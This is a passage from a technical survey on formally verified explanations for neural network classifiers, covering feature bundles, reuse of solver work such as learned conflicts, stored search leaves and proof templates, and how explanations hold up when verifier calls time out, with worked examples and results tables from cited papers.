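Let $B = \{b_1, \dots, b_n\}$ be the bundles, with every feature in exactly one of them. A set $K$ of bundles is a bundle explanation if one can free everything outside it:

$$N(x) = c \quad \text{for every } x \in D_{F \setminus U}, \qquad \text{where } U = \bigcup_{b \in K} b.$$

This is the definition of a sufficient set applied to $U$, so the union of the kept bundles is always sufficient. This guarantee is as strong as the one for an explanation made of single features.

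Minimality is weaker for bundles than for single features. A bundle explanation is minimal if freeing any one of its bundles allows a counterexample. By the same argument as for single features, no proper subset of its bundles is then sufficient, but a subset of its features that includes only part of a bundle may be sufficient.

In the eight-feature example, the weights of the free features must sum to less than 6.5, and the bundles are {x1, x2}, {x3, x4}, {x5, x6} and {x7, x8}.

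| Call | Bundle | Weight tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1, x2 | 2 | free |
| 2 | x3, x4 | 4 | free |
| 3 | x5, x6 | 9 | keep |
| 4 | x7, x8 | 16 | keep |

The pass takes four calls instead of eight but keeps four features instead of three. Freeing x5 alone would raise the free weight to just 6, so x5 stays only because it shares a bundle with x6.

Grouping features into bundles changes what counts as a minimal explanation, so it can change the result even with a perfect verifier. A batch search preserves minimality at the level of single features because it keeps splitting a batch that fails until it has decided whether to keep each feature.

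The features in a free bundle vary independently. Bassan and Katz mention an alternative in which the features would change only together, as when a whole patch of an image gets darker, and leave it for future work. That version would cover fewer inputs, so more bundles could be free. But the union of the kept bundles might no longer be sufficient in the ordinary sense, because changing one pixel of a free patch could still alter the decision.

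### A second pass inside the kept bundles

Running the deletion algorithm again on the features in the kept bundles, while leaving the other bundles free, restores minimality for single features. In the example, this second pass frees x5 (weight 6) but fails to free x6 (9), x7 (11) and x8 (13). The resulting explanation, {x6, x7, x8}, is minimal.

The earlier proof for deletion still applies, because the starting free set already has a proof. The two passes together return the same explanation as one plain pass that tries the features of the freed bundles first, so bundling can affect which minimal explanation they return. For example, if the first pass freed a bundle {x4, x7}, the second would end with the six-feature explanation from the first section.

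The repair costs four calls here, for a total of eight, so bundling has saved nothing. In general, suppose $m$ features form bundles of equal size $s$ and a fraction $p$ of the bundles stays. The first pass takes $m/s$ calls and the second takes $pm$, which gives

$$m \left( \frac{1}{s} + p \right) \text{ calls, fewer than } m \text{ when } p < 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

The example groups features into pairs and keeps half of the pairs, which is the break-even point. With the 49 squares of 16 pixels, keeping 12 squares would take 49 + 192 = 241 calls instead of 784. However, the calls that bundling avoids tend to be easy ones with few free features, and every call in the second pass starts from a large free set, so the running time may fall by a smaller proportion than the number of calls.

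The second pass can skip some verifier calls. If it has freed all but one of the features in a kept bundle, the last one has to stay, because the first pass already showed that they can't all be free. For example, once x5 is free, x6 has to stay, and no call is needed to check it.

The other shortcut reuses the counterexamples from the first pass. For each feature $j$ in a kept bundle, it restores the bundle's other features to their original values and evaluates the network once. If the decision still differs from the original, $j$ has to stay. In the example, suppose each counterexample sets all the free features to 0. For {x7, x8}, restoring x7 gives a score of 2.5 − 7 = −4.5, so x8 has to stay, and restoring x8 gives −2.5, so x7 has to stay. For {x5, x6}, restoring x5 gives −0.5, so x6 has to stay. Only x5 still needs a verifier call, so the total drops from eight calls to five.

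A user can also stop the second pass at any time, since the bundle explanation is already sufficient before it begins.

### How a bad partition enlarges the result

Suppose the smallest explanation has $k$ features. These features lie in at most $k$ bundles, and the union of those bundles is sufficient because it contains the whole explanation. If no bundle has more than $s$ features, some bundle explanation therefore has at most $ks$ features. The actual number depends on how widely the necessary features are spread across the bundles.

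The bundles {x1, x8}, {x2, x7}, {x3, x6} and {x4, x5} spread them as widely as pairs can. Their weights are 8, 6, 4 and 3. At most one bundle can be free, since even the two lightest weigh 7 together. Every bundle explanation then has at least six features, twice as many as necessary, because each of x6, x7 and x8 is paired with a light feature. A second pass without shortcuts would need six more calls, for a total of ten, which is more than deletion needs. The bundles {x1, x2, x3, x4, x5} and {x6, x7, x8} give the smallest explanation in two calls, but choosing them requires already knowing that explanation.

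**Image segments.** Bassan and Katz divide images with quickshift, which links each pixel to a nearby one in a denser part of the space of colours and positions and treats each cluster of linked pixels as a segment, or superpixel. SLIC, another common method, clusters pixels by three colour values and two coordinates (*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, 2025). Both methods follow visible edges, which may not be the boundaries that matter to the network. For example, a few black pixels next to the stroke of a handwritten digit may be necessary. If they share a segment with a large piece of empty background, the explanation has to include the whole segment.

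The same problem arises in methods without a verifier. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) notes that a fixed grid of 7 × 7 squares can miss explanations. It instead starts from large random segments, refines them, and repeats this with other starting segments. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) scores segments, then the parts inside them, much like a second pass, and merges the results from several partitions.

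A verified method can also try several partitions and keep the smallest result, but it can't keep only the features common to all the results. In the example, {x6, x7, x8} and {x1, x2, x3, x5, x6, x8} are both sufficient, but they share only x6 and x8. Keeping just those two would leave a weight of 11 free, well above the limit.

Segments remain common in recent work that does not use a verifier. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) searches for minimal sets of SLIC segments that keep at least 90% of the original score when the rest of the image is blurred. This tests only one replacement for the missing segments, whereas a bundle explanation holds for every allowed replacement. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) uses segments because choosing pixels individually can produce highly fragmented regions. Its guarantee is statistical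 and does not cover every allowed change to a particular image.

**Colour channels.** Verified methods also use bundles, usually without calling them that. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Boumazouza and colleagues (2026) treat each pixel as one feature and free its red, green and blue values together, which gives 1,024 features instead of 3,072. The guarantee then applies to whole pixels, so an explanation may keep a pixel when only its red value matters. Most readers probably lose nothing by this, since a single colour value means little to them.

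**Categories.** A one-hot encoding represents a category by several columns, with a 1 in the column for the actual value and 0 in the others. Boumazouza and colleagues propose treating each column as a separate feature between 0 and 1. The verifier then also checks inputs that belong to several categories at once, or to none. Suppose an object is red, "red" adds 2 to the score, "blue" and "green" each subtract 1, and the score is 3.5. Changing the colour to blue or green lowers the score to 0.5, and the decision holds. But if the columns vary independently, red can be off while blue and green are both on, which lowers the score to −0.5 and changes the decision.

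Bundling the columns makes "colour" a single item in the explanation, but it doesn't exclude these impossible inputs. To exclude them, the allowed set $D$ must contain only inputs with exactly one 1 among the columns. The shortcuts that rely on subsets and supersets still work with this restriction.

**Words and time steps.** A language model receives each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers that has meaning only as a whole, so the list is a natural bundle. One can group a series of sensor readings by time step, to show when the input mattered, or by sensor, to show which sensor mattered. This choice can change the length of the explanation. If one sensor determines the decision at all times, for example, the explanation contains only one bundle when the readings are grouped by sensor, but every bundle when they are grouped by time step.

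### The experiment on digits and clothing

Bassan and Katz repeated their earlier experiments with quickshift segments as bundles, using the same low-confidence images and one-hour limit. Each ratio in the next table is the size of the explanation found divided by a proven lower bound on the smallest possible size, so the best possible ratio is 1. The last column compares the explanation only with others made of the same segments.

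| Dataset | Features | Runs finished | Average time (s) | Ratio to smallest explanation | Ratio to smallest bundle explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | single pixels | 16% | 3,264.5 | 1.61 | – |
| MNIST | bundles | 100% | 115.3 | 5.13 | 1.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | single pixels | 100% | 140.8 | 1.23 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | bundles | 100% | 119.6 | 1.62 | 1.15 |

No run with bundles reached the time limit. On digits, runs with bundles were 28 times as fast as single-pixel runs, and the true factor is larger because the time limit cut off 84% of the single-pixel runs. On Fashion-MNIST, where the single-pixel runs were already quick, bundles reduced the running time by only 15%.

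The ratio to the smallest explanation got much worse on digits, rising from 1.61 to 5.13. Bassan and Katz describe this as a decrease of 352%, which is the difference between the two ratios multiplied by 100. The ratio actually became about 3.2 times as large. Their 39% for Fashion-MNIST is the same kind of figure, and the relative increase there is 32%. (The main text gives the single-pixel ratio for Fashion-MNIST as 1.19, but the 39% matches the 1.23 in the appendix.)

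These ratios reflect both larger explanations and a weaker lower bound. Bundles weaken the bound because a bundle that can change the decision proves only that at least one of its features is necessary. The table doesn't separate the two effects, so it doesn't show that the explanations themselves became 3.2 times as large. The smaller increase on Fashion-MNIST makes sense because explanations there cover more of the image. If the smallest explanation takes up 60% of the pixels, the whole image is only 1.67 times as large.

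Bassan and Katz also report improvements of 12% on MNIST and 8% on Fashion-MNIST when they measure against the smallest bundle explanation. These are again differences between ratios, from 1.61 to 1.49 and from 1.23 to 1.15, or about 7% in relative terms. They are weak evidence for bundles because the two ratios have different reference points. The bundle ratio doesn't count the unnecessary pixels that the partition adds to the explanation, so a poor partition can still give a ratio close to 1.

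The other argument for bundles is that people understand them more easily. Bassan and Katz call the bundle explanations less complex and more comprehensible, but they base this on inspecting sample images themselves. They chose images on which the network was confident, to get smaller explanations, so the samples don't represent the images in the table. A few connected patches may well be easier to read than hundreds of scattered pixels, but a user study would have to check whether people also draw the right conclusions from them. For example, a reader could easily assume that every part of a highlighted sleeve matters, when a handful of its pixels would have been enough.

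## Reusing solver work from one query to the next

Batches and bundles reduce the number of verifier calls. Reusing some of the work from earlier calls can also make each call faster. All the queries for one explanation share the same network, input and decision, and differ only in which features may vary, so a verifier that starts every call from scratch repeats much of its earlier search. In the formula $T = m \cdot \bar{t}$ from the first section, this reuse lowers the average time per call, $\bar{t}$, and leaves the number of calls, $m$, unchanged.

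### What stays valid when the free set changes

Freeing more features enlarges the region the verifier must check, and fixing some of them again shrinks it. Whether the region grows or shrinks determines which earlier results are still valid.

| Earlier result | If the region grows | If the region shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | valid | may lie outside the region |
| Conflict | may be wrong | valid |
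| List of case splits | valid, with new bounds | valid, with new bounds |

A conflict is a combination of ReLU states that the verifier has ruled out during branch and bound. For example, it may have proved that no counterexample in the region has ReLU 1 active and ReLU 2 inactive. Inputs with those states may exist, but none of them changes the decision. Like a full proof, a conflict still holds in any smaller region inside the original one.

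A complete list of case splits stays valid when the region changes, because every input makes each ReLU either active or inactive and so falls into one of the search's final cases. The verifier computes a new bound for each case, so reusing an old list can't cause a wrong answer, though it can waste time.

The toy network from the first section shows how a conflict can go wrong. Its output is y = −ReLU(p + q) − ReLU(−p − q), with p and q between −2 and 2. Suppose both are 0 in the original input and the decision holds while y is above −3. With only p free, each ReLU outputs at most 2, so y ≥ −4, which is not enough to prove that the decision holds. The verifier therefore splits on the first ReLU. In each case only one of the two ReLUs can be positive, so y ≥ −2 and the decision holds. The verifier has now ruled out both cases and can record each as a conflict, "first ReLU active" and "first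 ReLU inactive".

Next, q becomes free too. If the verifier kept both conflicts, they would exclude every case, and it would report a proof without computing anything. That proof would be wrong, because p = q = 2 gives y = −4, which changes the decision. The verifier can safely keep the list of two cases, because the new bound in each case is −4, so it finds no proof and goes on to look for the counterexample.

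### Which searches can reuse conflicts

After a proof, the deletion algorithm frees one more feature, so the region grows and the old conflicts may no longer hold. After a counterexample, it fixes that feature again and frees another, so neither the old region nor the new one contains the other. A plain pass can therefore never reuse a conflict under this rule, because every call frees a feature that no earlier call has freed.

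Counterexamples can't be reused directly in later queries either, because each one changes a feature that the pass then keeps fixed. They can still serve as starting points for an attack. Only the case splits remain as candidates for direct reuse.

Halving behaves differently because it tests part of a batch after the whole batch has failed. Suppose the features in $A$ were free when batch $B$ failed. Until the search has settled all of $B$, each query frees only features from $A \cup B$, even after some features of $B$ have joined the free set. Its region therefore lies inside the failed query's region, so all the conflicts from the failed query still hold.

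In the eight-feature example with the lightest features first, the second call of the halving run frees all eight features and fails. The next five calls free fewer features, so each could reuse the second call's conflicts. The first call frees x1 to x4 and succeeds, but later calls can't reuse its conflicts because each frees those four features and at least one more.

This is unfortunate because successful calls produce the most complete sets of conflicts. A successful call has to close every case, while a failed call stops at its first counterexample, possibly before closing any. The best source of conflicts to reuse is a call that times out, since it has searched for a long time and later queries in the batch have smaller regions.

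### Learned conflicts in Marabou

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) built this kind of reuse into the Marabou verifier in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. They call a new query a refinement of an old one if both concern the same network and the new query's input and output regions lie inside the old ones. They use the argument above to prove that a conflict remains valid under refinement.

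The explanation search of Elsaleh and colleagues is a form of halving, and its queries form a tree. A query that follows a failure or timeout on the same batch refines the earlier query and inherits its conflicts. They describe the queries that follow a proof as incomparable with the proved query because they test different features. In their pseudocode, however, the features freed by the proof stay free, so the next query's region contains the proved one. The two queries are therefore comparable, but the later one does not refine the earlier one. Under either description, the search is right not to pass on the conflicts from the proof.

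The pseudocode also passes on fewer conflicts than it could. When the earlier half of a batch fails, the search of the later half starts without any inherited conflicts, even if the whole batch had already failed. In the eight-feature run, the calls on x7 and x8 would reuse none of the conflicts from the failed call on all eight features, although those conflicts still hold.

The method works as follows:

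1. When the bounds close a case, Marabou records the ReLU states that define it as a conflict. It skips the conflict if it has already stored one for the same query that uses only some of those states.
2. Marabou files each conflict under the query that produced it. Every new query comes with a list of the earlier queries whose conflicts it may use.
3. At the start of a query, Marabou loads these conflicts into a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Each conflict becomes the condition that at least one of its ReLUs is in the other state.
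4. In each case that the usual bounds leave open, Marabou gives the SAT solver the ReLU states known so far. If they contradict the conditions, Marabou closes the case.
5. Otherwise, the SAT solver may derive further states. If a conflict rules out "ReLU 1 active, ReLU 2 inactive" and ReLU 1 is active, then ReLU 2 must be active too. Marabou adds this as a constraint.

Marabou also keeps its encoding of the network between calls and replaces only the constraints on the inputs and outputs. This is safe in both directions because the network doesn't change.

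The recorded conflicts are often longer than necessary because they contain every split on the way to the closed case, including splits that played no part in closing it. A conflict with 20 states has no effect until the new search has reached at least 19 of them. Elsaleh and colleagues leave shortening conflicts to future work because finding the unnecessary states takes extra analysis.

### Results on explanations and on two other tasks

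The paper's headline speedup of up to 1.9 times comes from input splitting, not from computing explanations. In input splitting, the verifier cuts a region in half whenever a query times out, then checks the halves separately. These queries concerned a controller for docking spacecraft. A third task was to find the largest distance within which a digit keeps its classification. In the next table, "effects" counts the cases closed and the ReLU states determined by inherited conflicts. Times, conflicts and effects are averages per task.

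| Task | Time without reuse (s) | Time with reuse (s) | Conflicts recorded | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input splitting | 84.1 | 43.9 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Robustness radius, MNIST | 315.6 | 233.5 | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Explanations, GTSRB | – | – | 92.1 | 2.3 |

For explanations, Elsaleh and colleagues used a convolutional network that classifies traffic signs and let the free features take any value in their domain. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts in calls that failed or timed out, and the comparison covers those 70. Within the time budget, reuse reduced the average explanation from 848.5 to 844.2 features, or by 0.5%. If reuse made no difference for the other 930 images, the average reduction over all 1,000 is about 0.3 features.

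The paper gives no speedup for this task, but plots explanation size against time. For about the first 20 seconds, the versions with and without reuse are close, and the one with reuse is sometimes slightly behind because recording conflicts takes time. After that, it tends to reach smaller explanations sooner. This could matter to someone who has to stop early, but the difference at the end is very small.

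Elsaleh and colleagues attribute the differences between the tasks to how often one query refines another. Input splitting always produces refinements, whereas the explanation search does so only after failures and timeouts. The quality of the inherited conflicts probably also matters. In input splitting, they always come from queries that used up their time limit, while in the explanation search many come from calls that stopped early at a counterexample. The explanation task recorded about 40 conflicts for every effect, compared with about five in input splitting.

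Inherited conflicts may be most useful for the queries that halving repeats. If the first attempt timed out, the verifier can use its conflicts on the second attempt to skip cases already ruled out, leaving more time for the rest. The experiment doesn't measure this effect separately.

### Starting from the leaves of the last search

FaVeX reuses case splits. It stores the ReLU states that define each leaf of the branch-and-bound search tree, where a leaf is a case that has not been split further. The next call starts from these cases instead of from the undivided region. This also works when the region grows, so it suits one-at-a-time testing.

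De Palma and colleagues give an example with a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine measurements. In one query, measurements 1 to 5 and 8 may each move by up to 0.6. The bound for the whole region is too weak, so the verifier splits on ReLU 13. It closes the active case, splits the inactive one on ReLU 11, and closes both parts. This leaves three leaves:

- ReLU 13 is active.
- ReLU 13 is inactive and ReLU 11 is active.
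- Both are inactive.

The next query also frees measurement 9 and starts from these three cases. Repeating the whole search would take five bound computations, one for the whole region and one for each of the four cases created by the two splits. Starting from the three cases takes three, if the bounds still hold. In the paper's example they don't, and the verifier eventually times out.

More generally, suppose the stored tree has $L$ leaves and the new query needs $e$ further splits. Starting from the leaves takes $L + 2e$ bound computations, because each split creates two new cases. A search from scratch that makes the same splits takes $2(L + e) - 1$. Reuse therefore saves $L - 1$ computations, a fraction of

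$$\frac{L-1}{2(L+e)-1} < \frac{1}{2}.$$

The saving in time can be larger, because starting from the leaves lets FaVeX's verifier skip the upper levels of the tree, which it would otherwise process one after another. It can process up to 2,000 cases in parallel on a graphics processor. But the formula assumes that the old splits are still useful. If the region has shrunk enough for a single bound to settle the query, checking all the old leaves wastes computation.

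The idea comes from *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), which applies it when the network changes and the region stays the same. Developers often modify a trained network slightly, for example by rounding its weights to save memory, and then have to verify it again. The paper's tool, IVAN, starts from the search tree from verifying the original network. In the paper's worked example, a search from scratch takes nine bound computations, while starting from the tree's five leaves takes five.

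IVAN also improves the tree before reusing it. It measures how much each split raised the lower bound on the original network, removes splits that helped little, and keeps only one of the two branches below each removed split. The smaller tree still covers every input, and in the example it has three leaves, so three bound computations are enough. When IVAN needs further splits, it prioritizes ReLUs whose earlier splits worked well. With these changes, Ugare and colleagues measured average speedups of 2.4 times on digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers and 3.8 times on aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

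FaVeX uses a simplified version without these improvements. That may be a missed opportunity, because when Ugare and colleagues tested each change alone, adjusting the preferences for ReLUs usually helped more than starting from the old leaves. However, they tested modified networks, and neither paper tests the improvements on explanations.

### When FaVeX discards leaves

FaVeX doesn't always start from the previous tree. It follows three rules:

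- If the number of stored leaves exceeds a limit $k$, the next call starts from scratch.
- If a call times out while FaVeX is testing features one at a time, the next call also starts from scratch. De Palma and colleagues expect that the inherited leaves would probably cause another timeout.
- If a batch call times out, the next call uses the leaves from the call before it.

The published pseudocode also has a flaw in how it handles timeouts. When time runs out, it stores the cases still waiting but omits the one the verifier has just failed to close. The stored list then no longer covers every input, so a later call that starts from it could report a proof without checking the missing case. This does no harm in FaVeX as described, because it never starts from the leaves of a timed-out call. Anyone reusing those leaves would need to store the missing case too.

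### Gains on small networks and none on large ones

De Palma and colleagues measured the effect of leaf reuse by adding it to halving and changing nothing else. The next table gives the average time per explanation. FC-50x2 is the fully connected network with 100 ReLUs.

| Network and dataset | Halving (s) | With leaf reuse (s) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-50x2, GTSRB | 476.55 | 275.47 | −42% |
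| FC-50x2, CIFAR-10 | 197.55 | 110.91 | −44% |
| CNN-3, MNIST | 1,026.67 | 1,040.82 | +1% |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 1,367.25 | 1,374.40 | +1% |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 9,165.06 | 9,116.13 | −1% |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 8,284.12 | 8,231.01 | −1% |

The explanations on FC-50x2 stayed practically the same size, as expected, since reuse changes only the speed of each call. A faster call can still change the result if it finishes just before the time limit instead of just after. The table omits the digit task on FC-50x2 and the network with 20 ReLUs because a general-purpose solver handled those queries before the verifier made any splits of its own, so there were no leaves to reuse.

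On the two convolutional networks, reuse made almost no difference. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the number of ReLUs, which is so large that a split that helped in one query is unlikely to help in the next. Timeouts may also contribute, because after a batch timeout the stored leaves come from an older query that is less similar to the new one.

They also varied the limit $k$ in the complete FaVeX system, which includes attacks and the switch to single features. The table again shows seconds per explanation.

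| Network and dataset | k = 25 | k = 500 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-50x2, GTSRB | 40.95 | 29.42 | 30.48 |
| FC-50x2, CIFAR-10 | 14.44 | 13.90 | 13.92 |
| CNN-3, MNIST | 612.75 | 629.48 | 785.96 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 1,139.99 | 1,150.82 | 1,204.79 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 4,446.53 | 4,889.95 | 4,658.70 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 6,542.63 | 6,532.98 | 6,759.26 |

De Palma and colleagues call FaVeX relatively insensitive to the limit. That holds for most rows, but on FC-50x2 with traffic signs, explanations were 39% slower with a limit of 25 than with a limit of 500. On CNN-3 with digits, explanations were 28% slower with no limit than with a limit of 25. A limit of 500 is a reasonable default, since it stays within 10% of the best time in every row.

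The ablation has no run with reuse switched off, so it can't show how much reuse contributes to the complete system. The contribution may be small on CIFAR-10 with FC-50x2. Leaf reuse alone saved 44% there, but in the complete system the three limits differ by only 4%. The attacks already replace many of the verifier calls that would have benefited from stored leaves.

FaVeX could save more work by combining leaf reuse with the rule for conflicts, which neither it nor the Marabou method does. After a failed batch, the next query has a smaller region, so any leaf that the failed call closed is still closed. FaVeX nevertheless computes new bounds for all the stored leaves. If it recorded which ones were closed, it could skip them until the region grew beyond that of the failed call. For example, if a batch call had closed 90 of 100 leaves before it failed, the next query would have to check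 only the other ten.

### Sharing proofs between layers

Verifiers that only propagate bounds make no case splits, so they have no conflicts or leaves to reuse. Fischer and colleagues proposed another kind of reuse for them in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2022). Das, Ugare and colleagues report in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) that it reduced the computation needed for verification by up to 2.9 times.

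The method stores templates, which are boxes of values at an intermediate layer with a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. To build one, the verifier proves a query and takes the ranges it computed at that layer. It then widens them as long as it can still prove that the remaining layers give the same decision. For a new query, the verifier propagates bounds only up to that layer. If the new ranges fit inside the template, the decision holds and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

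A template concerns only the later layers, so it stays valid whether the input region grows or shrinks. The verifier only has to check that the new ranges fit inside the template. Because the template is wider than the original query's ranges, it can also cover a somewhat larger region.

Whether templates save time depends on how often they fit. For a network with $L$ layers of equal cost and templates at layer $k$, Das and colleagues derive a speedup of

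$$S = \frac{1}{1 + h - \rho\,\frac{L-k}{L}},$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of queries that fit a template and $h$ is the cost of building and checking templates, relative to the cost of verifying all the queries without them. With seven layers, templates at layer 2 and 80% of queries fitting, the speedup would be 2.3 times if $h$ were 0. If no query fits, only the extra cost remains.

They tested this on queries that let a small set of pixels take any value, with 75,000 queries per image. The existing method, with one template at each of layers 2 and 3, was up to 1.91 times as fast as verification without templates on some networks and up to 14% slower on others. The largest speedup was on a digit network trained to be provably robust, where 87% of the queries fitted a template. On a digit network trained only against attacks, 0.5% of the queries fitted a template, and verification became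 slower.

Das and colleagues explain the variation by which ReLUs are undecided, meaning that they could be either active or inactive. A template that covers several queries must allow for every ReLU that is undecided in any of them. If the queries leave different ReLUs undecided, the template becomes too wide for the verifier to prove anything from it. Later layers usually vary less between queries, so templates fit more often there but save less work, because fewer layers remain.

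The FastCert tool tries 200 sample queries per image, then chooses the layers and the number of templates or decides to use none. On the digit network trained against attacks, this selection turned a 9% slowdown into a 1.17x speedup. Where templates didn't help, it cut the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6%.

Nobody seems to have tried templates on explanations, where conditions are less favourable. Explaining an image takes about a thousand queries instead of 75,000, so 200 samples would be a fifth of the work. The free set also grows during a run, which leaves more ReLUs undecided, and a template from an early query is unlikely to cover a late one. Templates would fit best in FAME's last step, which tests the remaining features one at a time using only bounds. By then the free set changes little between queries, and a template slightly wider than the current ranges might cover several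 of the remaining features.

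## What the explanation still guarantees when the verifier times out

Even with these savings, many calls on large networks reach the time limit and return unknown. The proof that one deletion pass gives a minimal explanation assumes that no call times out. When one does, the search has to keep or free a feature without establishing whether the decision depends on it.

### Keeping or freeing an unanswered feature

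Keeping the feature in the explanation after a timeout leaves the set of free features unchanged, and the last proof still covers that set. The explanation therefore remains sufficient, but it may not be minimal, because a longer call might have proved that the feature could be freed. Freeing the feature without that proof could make the explanation insufficient.

In the eight-feature example, a set can be free as long as its weights sum to less than 6.5. Suppose a pass that tries the lightest features first frees x1 to x4, and the call on x5 then times out. The pass keeps x5 in the explanation and continues with a free weight of 4. Freeing x6, x7 or x8 would raise that weight to 7, 9 or 11 respectively, so the verifier finds a counterexample for each. The resulting explanation, {x5, x6, x7, x8}, is sufficient, but x5 could still be removed because x1 to x5 together weigh only 6.

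Freeing x5 after the timeout would have been correct here, but only by luck. If the call on x6 had timed out instead, with x1 to x5 already free, freeing x6 would have raised the free weight to 9. The pass would then have returned {x7, x8}, which doesn't fix the decision.

### Certified and undecided features

Even after some calls have timed out, it is often possible to prove that particular features have to stay. Let $E$ be the explanation and $A$ the final free set, which a proof covers. Call a kept feature $j$ *certified* if the verifier found a counterexample that changes only $j$ and features in $A$:

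$$x \in D_{A \cup \{j\}} \quad \text{with } N(x) \neq c.$$

Every sufficient subset of $E$ then contains $j$, as with the successful attacks in FAME. A feature kept because of a timeout has no such counterexample, so it is *undecided*.

If $E$ has $p$ certified and $u$ undecided features, every minimal explanation inside $E$ contains all $p$ certified features and has at most $p + u$ features in total. If $u = 0$, $E$ is minimal. In the example, x6, x7 and x8 are certified and x5 is undecided, so at most one feature can still go. (The distance measure of Boumazouza and colleagues also counts undecided features, but there they come from failed attacks.)

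A certified feature is necessary only within this explanation. For example, x7 is certified here, but {x1, x2, x3, x5, x6, x8} is sufficient without it. All six features in that set are certified too, so the number of certified features is not a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation.

A time limit on the whole run also leaves features undecided, because the search never reaches some of them. For their one-hour runs, Bassan and Katz plotted the size of the current explanation and the share of features settled so far, which the size alone would not have shown.

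Wu, Li and colleagues' check in VeriX+ returns only true or false, and false can mean either a counterexample or an unknown result, so it doesn't record which kept features are undecided. It also stops at the first rival class for which the solver gives no answer, so it can miss a counterexample for one of the remaining rivals that would show that the feature must be kept. With ten classes, trying them all would take at most eight more solver runs.

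### How deletion and halving can come to disagree

Halving and deletion return the same explanation if they use the same order and the verifier answers every call. This relies on the fact that if a set can be free, so can all its subsets. That fact still holds when calls time out, but the verifier's results may not show it, since the verifier may prove a large set within its time limit and time out on a smaller set inside it.

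Freeing more features usually makes a proof harder, but the running time also depends on which ReLUs the verifier splits. It chooses them using bounds that change with the region, so a smaller region can lead to a worse choice. The verifier that De Palma and colleagues use also starts its first attack from a random point, and FaVeX reuses case splits and attack results from earlier calls. The same query can therefore end differently at two points in a run, or on two machines.

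Suppose the verifier times out with x1, x2 and x3 free but finds a proof with x1 to x4 free. Deletion keeps x3, frees x4 and x5, and returns {x3, x6, x7, x8}. Halving first tests x1 to x4 together, so it never runs the query that times out, and it returns {x6, x7, x8}.

Timeouts alone don't cause such a difference. Suppose that whenever the verifier proves a set within the time limit, it would also prove every subset within the limit. Then batching and deletion return the same explanation, however many calls time out. If a batch passes, deletion would free all its features one by one. If deletion frees all of them, its last call is the same as the batch call, so the batch would pass too. FaVeX gives batches a shorter limit, but this makes no difference either, because the search tests the features of a failed batch again with the full limit.

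On all six image networks of Wu, Li and colleagues, deletion and halving give average explanation sizes that agree to a tenth of a pixel, whichever of the two feature orders is used. The sets could still differ, but the equal averages suggest that such reversals are rare on networks of that size.

### Retries, longer limits and a second pass

Repeating a call with the same limit is rarely worthwhile unless something else changes, such as the attack's starting point or the rule for choosing splits. If the verifier has stored a complete list of the cases it reached, a retry can start from those.

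A longer time limit may let the verifier finish a call, but the time needed can grow quickly. If each further level of splits doubles the number of cases, raising the limit from 60 to 120 seconds allows only about one more level. It makes sense to use a short limit during the pass and save the long one for the features still undecided at the end.

A call may also return unknown before it reaches the time limit. In one experiment by De Palma and colleagues on the largest digit network, the average explanation had 452 unknown pixels. If all of them had timed out at the 60-second limit, those calls alone would have taken 27,120 seconds, but the whole run took 14,318. On a smaller network, 248 unknown pixels took at most 11 seconds each on average. The paper doesn't explain what ended these calls early. A longer limit would help only if the verifier could use the extra time.

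A second pass can shrink the explanation only if some verifier calls timed out in the first. It starts from the final free set, calls the verifier again on each undecided feature, and frees the feature if the verifier finds a proof. Certified features don't need another call because their counterexamples remain valid as the free set grows.

The free set has often grown since the first attempt, which makes a proof harder and a counterexample easier to find. In the lightest-first run above, nothing joined the free set after the call on x5 timed out, so the second call is the same as the first and needs more time to find the proof that frees x5.

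The heaviest-first order gives a different outcome. Suppose the verifier can't finish any proof while x7 is free. The pass keeps x8 because of a counterexample and x7 because of a timeout. It then frees x6, x5 and x4, which weigh 6 together, and finds counterexamples for x3, x2 and x1. Testing x7 in the second pass raises the free weight to 11, so counterexamples are common and a quick attack will probably certify x7. Trying an attack on every undecided feature before making any long calls could therefore save a lot of time.

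### Letting the unknown features vary

FaVeX can also deal with timeouts during the pass itself. De Palma and colleagues define a *verifier-optimal* explanation, which divides the features into three groups:

- *Invariants* are features that the search has freed after a proof.
- *Counterfactuals* are features for which the verifier found a counterexample.
- *Unknowns* are features for which it found neither.

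The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns. It differs from the standard definition mainly in that later verifier calls let the unknowns vary, as well as the invariants and the feature being tested. The counterfactuals stay fixed.

Letting unknown features vary is meant to help the search find counterexamples. In a standard pass, a feature whose call times out is fixed at its original value again, so the next call covers almost the same region. That region can be too large for the verifier to complete a proof and still contain few or no counterexamples, so one call after another may time out. If the unknown features vary too, the region grows until counterexamples become easier to find, and a call can stop as soon as it finds one.

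De Palma and colleagues compared the two definitions using the same verifier, search and feature order, allowing 60 seconds per call. They averaged the results over ten images for CNN-3 and three for the larger CNN-7.

| Network and dataset | Definition | Pixels kept | With counterexample | Unknown | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | standard | 247.80 | 0 | 247.80 | 2,690 |
| CNN-3, MNIST | verifier-optimal | 254.70 | 160.30 | 94.40 | 613 |
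| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | standard | 461.00 | 0 | 461.00 | 8,984 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | verifier-optimal | 462.10 | 210.40 | 251.70 | 1,151 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | standard | 452.00 | 0 | 452.00 | 14,318 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | verifier-optimal | 456.66 | 207.33 | 249.33 | 4,447 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | standard | 730.67 | 0 | 730.67 | 25,487 |
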